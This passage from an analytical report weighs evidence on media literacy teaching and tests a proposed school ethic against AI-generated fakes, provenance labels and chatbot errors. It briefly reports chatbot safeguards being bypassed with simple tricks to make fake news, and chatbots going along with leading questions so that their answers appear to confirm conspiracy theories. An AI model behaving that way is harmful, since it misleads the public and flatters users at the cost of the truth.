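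An older meta-analysis, Jeong, Cho and Hwang's *Media Literacy Interventions* (2012), covered 51 studies on topics such as advertising and violence as well as news. It found an average effect of 0.37, and again more sessions helped, but programmes with more components worked less well. That finding is particularly relevant to Pörksen, because his subject would have a great many components and the pressure to add others would be strong. Sandra Cortesi of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Frankfurt conference, as epd medien documents, that her team had examined more than 45 frameworks for what young people should learn about the digital world and ended up with 17 areas. A subject that tried to cover them all in one hour a week might well teach none of them properly.

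### When checking makes things worse

Telling people to look things up can also backfire. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) reports five experiments in which Americans judged real news articles. In the first, about 3,000 participants judged articles published within the previous two days, which professional fact-checkers rated separately. Those encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true than those who just read it.

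In another of the experiments, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had rightly rejected it at first, 17.6% now called it true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it now rejected it.

Search results are the likely cause. When a false story is new, reliable outlets have often not covered it yet, and the first results may come from sites that repeat it. People who searched for the article's own headline or address were especially likely to land on such sites.

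This is a problem for the view that "check first, publish later" is enough. Waiting also helps less than one might hope, because the effect appeared even with articles several months old. But the participants were only told to search and had no training in how to choose among the results. A fact-checker would look up the *source* of the story and skip the sites that echo it. So the two studies are fairly consistent: pupils need to learn a specific way of checking, and a teacher who only tells them to do their own research may leave them worse off.

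Lessons can also make people doubt too much. *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) tested short media literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones. This gives some experimental support to boyd's worry about lessons in doubt, at least for short tips. It would be sensible to judge any new subject by whether pupils accept good reporting as well as whether they reject bad reporting.

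### From six lessons to a subject

The effects of short lessons may also wear off. *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment Between Mainstream and False News in the United States and India* (Guess et al., 2020) tested a list of tips for spotting false news. Americans who were shown the tips became 26.5% better at telling mainstream from false headlines, and some of the gain remained several weeks later. A highly educated Indian sample improved by 17.5% but lost the gain within weeks. In a largely rural part of northern India, the tips had no effect.

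A much longer course did better in a similar setting. *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), by Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues, reports a field experiment run with a government agency in the Indian state of Bihar. It offered a four-month curriculum on health misinformation and involved some 13,500 pupils from 583 villages. The pupils got better at telling true from false information and relied less on unreliable sources. The effects were still there four months after the course and extended to political misinformation, which the course had not covered. This is evidence that such skills can transfer. However, this was a special programme overseen by researchers. A regular subject has to cope with tired teachers, marks and inconvenient timetable slots, though it can also repeat the material over several years.

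Even if Pörksen's school subject started tomorrow, it would do nothing directly for Jana and the other parents in her group, who left school long ago. The sociologist Anna-Katharina Meßmer argued in Frankfurt, as epd medien reports, that digital information skills belong in adult education and workplaces too. In Schiller and Seele's survey of ARD's offers, people over twenty hardly appear unless they are teachers or parents. In the Bihar study, however, the parents of pupils who took the course also became better at recognising false information, although nobody had taught them. Perhaps some German parents would learn from their children as well.

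These experiments mostly measure whether people can tell true from false, which is competence by Pörksen's own distinction. Maturity is what a pupil would need when they have a juicy, unproven story about a teacher and no researcher is watching, and they must decide whether to forward it or look for the teacher's side first. The trials don't show what pupils would do then, and this is the part of the subject Pörksen cares about most.

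A state could test whether lessons have this effect. Baden-Württemberg is changing its timetable anyway, and could draw lots to decide which schools teach the five maxims a year earlier than the rest. Some months later, researchers could show pupils from both groups a mock class chat among invented people that includes an unverified accusation, and count how many pupils pass the accusation on.

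## Does the idea still work when AI produces the content?

Pörksen has said fairly little about generative AI. The text that looks most relevant is a conversation with the computer scientist and AI critic Joseph Weizenbaum that took place sometime between 1998 and 2000. It was published in German in 2000 as *Das Menschenbild der Künstlichen Intelligenz* and in English in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. Weizenbaum, who in the 1960s wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, died in 2008.

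The conversation is about whether a human being is anything more than a machine, so it offers no advice about deepfakes, but one of Weizenbaum's examples is useful here. A young man feels a hand on his shoulder. It may be comfort if he is sitting in a library after a quarrel with his girlfriend, or an arrest if he is waiting at a railway station while the police are looking for him. Weizenbaum's point is that a description means little without its context, and the same is true of a video clip.

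Pörksen's remarks on generative AI come mainly from the Munich podcast of October 2024. He spoke of a "democratisation of media manipulation" and called ChatGPT our second great contact with AI, after the algorithms that sort social media feeds. He said autocracies such as Russia and China were using troll armies and deepfakes to undermine people's ideas of truth. That same month, Germany's education ministers agreed on recommendations for AI in schools. Pörksen complained that even the basic concepts were wrong, because the ministers had not decided whether they wanted an education with clear norms or a technical toy.

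Pörksen's comments on AI repeat his older diagnosis and add that the tools are now cheaper. He has not worked out how the five maxims apply to synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered. The following test of the maxims is therefore this report's analysis, not his.

### Looking closely is no longer enough

In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported on an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people judged whether images were real or AI-made. They were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgements, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Image generators have improved since.

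*Synthetic disinformation detection among German information elites* (Vief, Bösch and colleagues, 2025) reviews older experiments with similar results. In one, 280 people judged images and got about 60% right. A list of ten tell-tale signs made them slightly better at spotting fakes but worse at recognising real pictures. In another, people judged videos with 57.6% accuracy, though their average confidence was above 73%. Like the short media literacy tips, lessons in spotting fakes could make pupils doubt real content.

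A third experiment is more favorable to Pörksen's idea. Its 316 Korean participants read a false message about Mark Zuckerberg, some with a synthetic video attached. The video made the message more credible. Teaching people about disinformation in general reduced the damage as much as teaching them about deepfakes did, and sometimes more.

In GMK's *Aufwachsen mit KI* (2026), the media trainer Frank Schlegel describes asking teachers to play a game of "AI or not?" and draw up a checklist for recognising fakes. The teachers concluded that this was no longer possible, as he had intended. Six-fingered hands and garbled lettering have largely disappeared from AI images. Detection software isn't reliable either. When Schlegel runs one image through eight free detectors, their results usually differ widely, and he got an AI image past one of them using a prompt written by ChatGPT.

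Between September 2023 and January 2024, Vief and colleagues interviewed professionals who deal with disinformation in German politics, administration, business and journalism. Thirty-six of them explained how they check content. For pictures and video, all ten journalists said they compare the item with outside sources, but only five of the other 26 did. Thirteen described no method. These are self-reports and don't show whether the methods work, but the pattern matches the experiment on lateral reading.

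The journalists' habits aren't perfect, though. One of them said that when in doubt, you can ask your own followers. That is quick, but it means publishing the item to a large audience before verifying it.

Vief and colleagues conclude that the central question is whether the information is correct, not whether the medium is genuine. A fact-checker told them about footage of two buildings collapsing after Israeli rocket attacks. People kept passing it off as new when it was two or three years old, and even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged it because the footage was real.

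### What a label can prove

If looking at the picture doesn't help, a user can look at its provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was changed. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the coalition of media and technology companies behind it. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera or program records when and with which tool it made the file.
2. It computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a cryptographic key.
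3. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry for each change.
4. The viewer's software checks the signatures and computes the fingerprint again. If someone has altered the file without recording it, the fingerprints won't match.

A valid record shows who vouches for the file and that nobody has secretly changed it since, but not that the caption is true. Records are easily lost, because screenshots don't carry them over and many platforms remove them from uploads. Some AI companies therefore also hide a watermark in the pixels or sound, which survives a good deal of copying but can only be found by a matching detector. A missing record or watermark proves almost nothing, since most genuine phone videos have neither.

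A visible label doesn't help if nobody acts on it. On 15 February 2026, the German public broadcaster ZDF showed an AI-generated video as real in a report on the American immigration agency ICE, although the logo of OpenAI's video generator Sora was visible. ZDF corrected the error, apologised and recalled the correspondent. Schlegel uses the case in his workshops as an example of journalism correcting itself. Private users who make the same mistake usually face no such procedure and may never find out they were wrong.

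Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to label their output in a machine-readable form, and requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose it. The Act set both duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies whose generators were already on the market until February 2027 to add the labels, but it left the date for disclosing deepfakes unchanged.

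Under the law, AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no disclosure if a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it, so a responsible editor can take the place of a label. The duty to disclose also doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. These are the people Pörksen wants to behave like editors, so responsible publishing would have to depend on his ethic in their case, with some help from defamation law.

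### "That's just AI"

The spread of fakes also gives people an excuse to reject genuine recordings. Researchers call this the liar's dividend.

In May 2025 a Syrian man helped stop an attacker at Hamburg's central station. Social media users then claimed that he didn't exist, because two pictures showed him in the same pose in different places. The picture of him on a platform was AI-generated, but the one at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was a real photograph, and several journalists had spoken to him.

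Schlegel gave this case to the staff of a vocational college in autumn 2025 and let them use any tool. About two thirds solved it. Some of the rest decided that the whole report was a lie, and one teacher had "read somewhere" that the fact-checkers at CORRECTIV leaned left. The method failed where people trusted no source, as it did with the girl in danah boyd's essay.

Scepticism has to apply to claims that something is fake as well as to the content itself. "It's a fake" is a factual claim, and forwarding it without checking breaks the same rule as forwarding the fake.

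Provenance checks carry a related risk, which Pörksen illustrates without mentioning AI. In his introduction to the 2023 translation, he recalls a parable that Weizenbaum made up over dinner, the "Curriculum Vitae of a Counterexample". Somebody finds a fact that contradicts what scientists believe. The scientists ask who this person is, which school of thought they come from and where they have published, and may dismiss the counterexample because of the answers before anyone has examined it. A bystander who films a policeman hitting someone likewise has no reputation and no signed file, which is a good reason to wait before judging the film but doesn't justify calling it false.

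### No author to question

The source of a chatbot's answer is hard to analyse. A company runs the system and may be liable for it, but nobody there has researched the question or vouches for the answer.

People nevertheless use such answers as testimony. Wannenmacher (2026), in *ChatGPT als Kronzeuge*, describes how a supposed interview with an AI circulated as a revelation of a coming world war, and how others shared chatbot answers as proof of chemtrails, the poisons that aircraft supposedly spray on us. When a chatbot goes along with leading questions, its answers can make an old conspiracy theory look confirmed. A screenshot of the answer may leave out the earlier questions that led to it. Readers should ask to see those questions and treat the answer as a tip that still needs a source.

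AI assistants also make mistakes on ordinary questions about the news. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a serious problem in 31%, for instance because a claim didn't appear in the source cited for it, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, so they have an interest in the result. The study tested assistants from the middle of 2025, and today's may do considerably better or fail in other ways. But even if an assistant is right nine times in ten, nothing in its answers shows which one is wrong, so the user still has to open the link and check that the claim is there.

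AI also makes it harder to hear the other side. ntv's *KI überzeugt bei Debatten mehr als echte Politiker* (2026) reports on research in which language models imitated politicians' statements and seemed more convincing than the politicians themselves. Someone searching online for an accused politician's answer could find an invented one that sounds better than the real one. It is safer to get the reply from the politician's own website or from a reporter who has spoken to them.

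### A video of the mayor

In another invented case, Deniz gets a 40-second video from his cousin four days before a local election. In it, the mayor, Petra Lindner, stands in a car park and tells someone off camera that after the election she will close the outdoor pool and sell the land to a developer she knows. Her face and voice are exactly right. Deniz, who swims at the pool twice a week, is furious.

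He can't conclude much from how real the video looks. The file has no provenance record, but the messenger app would probably have removed one anyway. He searches for a still from the video and finds no earlier version, so it doesn't seem to be an old clip with a new caption, though a new fake would give the same result.

His cousin got it from a local Facebook group, where an eleven-day-old account without a real name had posted it. Deniz asks a chatbot, which tells him that the video is probably genuine and gives two links. Both pages show the same Facebook post. The local newspaper hasn't reported on it yet. Lindner wrote on her official page an hour ago that the video is a fake. She would probably write that whether or not it was real, but anyone who passes on the video ought to pass on her denial too.

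Deniz then checks the allegation instead of the video. The council's papers are online, and they show that it voted in March to renovate the pool. A sale would need another vote, so Lindner couldn't carry out the plan alone. Deniz still doesn't know whether she said those words.

The story is plainly relevant, which makes this decision harder than Jana's decision about the screenshot of the teacher. Voters need to know by Sunday. The same deadline is why someone would release a fake on a Wednesday, when there is hardly time to refute it.

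Deniz sends the video only to the newspaper, with a link to the earliest post he found. In the Facebook group he posts the council's decision from March and asks every candidate to say whether they will keep the pool. He can verify all of that, and it is useful to voters even if the video is fake. If the paper confirms the recording by Saturday, he will share the report.

If Lindner did say it and the paper doesn't confirm it in time, Deniz's restraint will have helped her. But the council would still have to approve a sale, so people could fight it after the election. If the video is fake, Lindner can't get back the votes she loses because of it.

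### Too much to check

Deniz spent most of an evening on this, while somebody may have made the video in a few minutes. In August 2026, as Schäfer reported in *Fake News*, CORRECTIV showed how easily people can use common chatbots to make convincing fake news reports. Simple tricks got past some of the safeguards, though the systems differed a good deal.

Nobody can spend an evening checking each item, so users have to judge relevance and proportion first. Most doubtful posts concern nothing the user needs to decide or pass on, and the user loses nothing by ignoring them. Deniz had a reason to look into the mayor's video because he was about to vote, but he would have had no reason to look into one about a mayor three hundred kilometres away.

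Easier production doesn't automatically mean more influence, either. In the University of Bamberg's *Interview on Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT*, the political scientist Andreas Jungherr points out that the impact of disinformation depends on many factors besides how hard it is to make. Even a thousand fake articles change very little unless somebody gets people to read them.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit*, the Swiss-based media theorist Felix Stalder (2026) argues that people use AI to shape public debate to their own ends. He rejects the idea that AI itself is taking over, since he thinks it is not autonomous and won't become so. This fits Pörksen's idea well, because his maxims are addressed to people. Someone made the mayor's video, even if Deniz never finds out who, and blaming "the AI" would excuse that person.

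Stalder's prediction about autonomy is much less secure than his point about responsibility. AI agents can already write and answer messages for hours without anyone approving each one, and the person who started them may never have read what they posted. In such cases, "check first, publish later" implies that people shouldn't let software publish anything in their name that no human has read, which is stricter than any rule Pörksen has stated. Dishonest operators will ignore this rule, as dishonest people ignored the maxims before AI.

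That is why some researchers would rather rely on regulation. In the University of Erfurt's *Interview with the Salzburger Nachrichten*, Professor Thiel, who works on democracy and digital policy, doubts that individual media literacy is a possible or even sensible defence against faked audio. Interviews by Vief and colleagues give this view some support: none of the people from politics and administration described any way of checking a recording, and the journalists mostly depended on special software or the experts who write it. When a relative's voice asks for money, families can at least ring back on a number they already have, but voters who hear a leaked recording of a minister depend on a newsroom with the contacts to check it.
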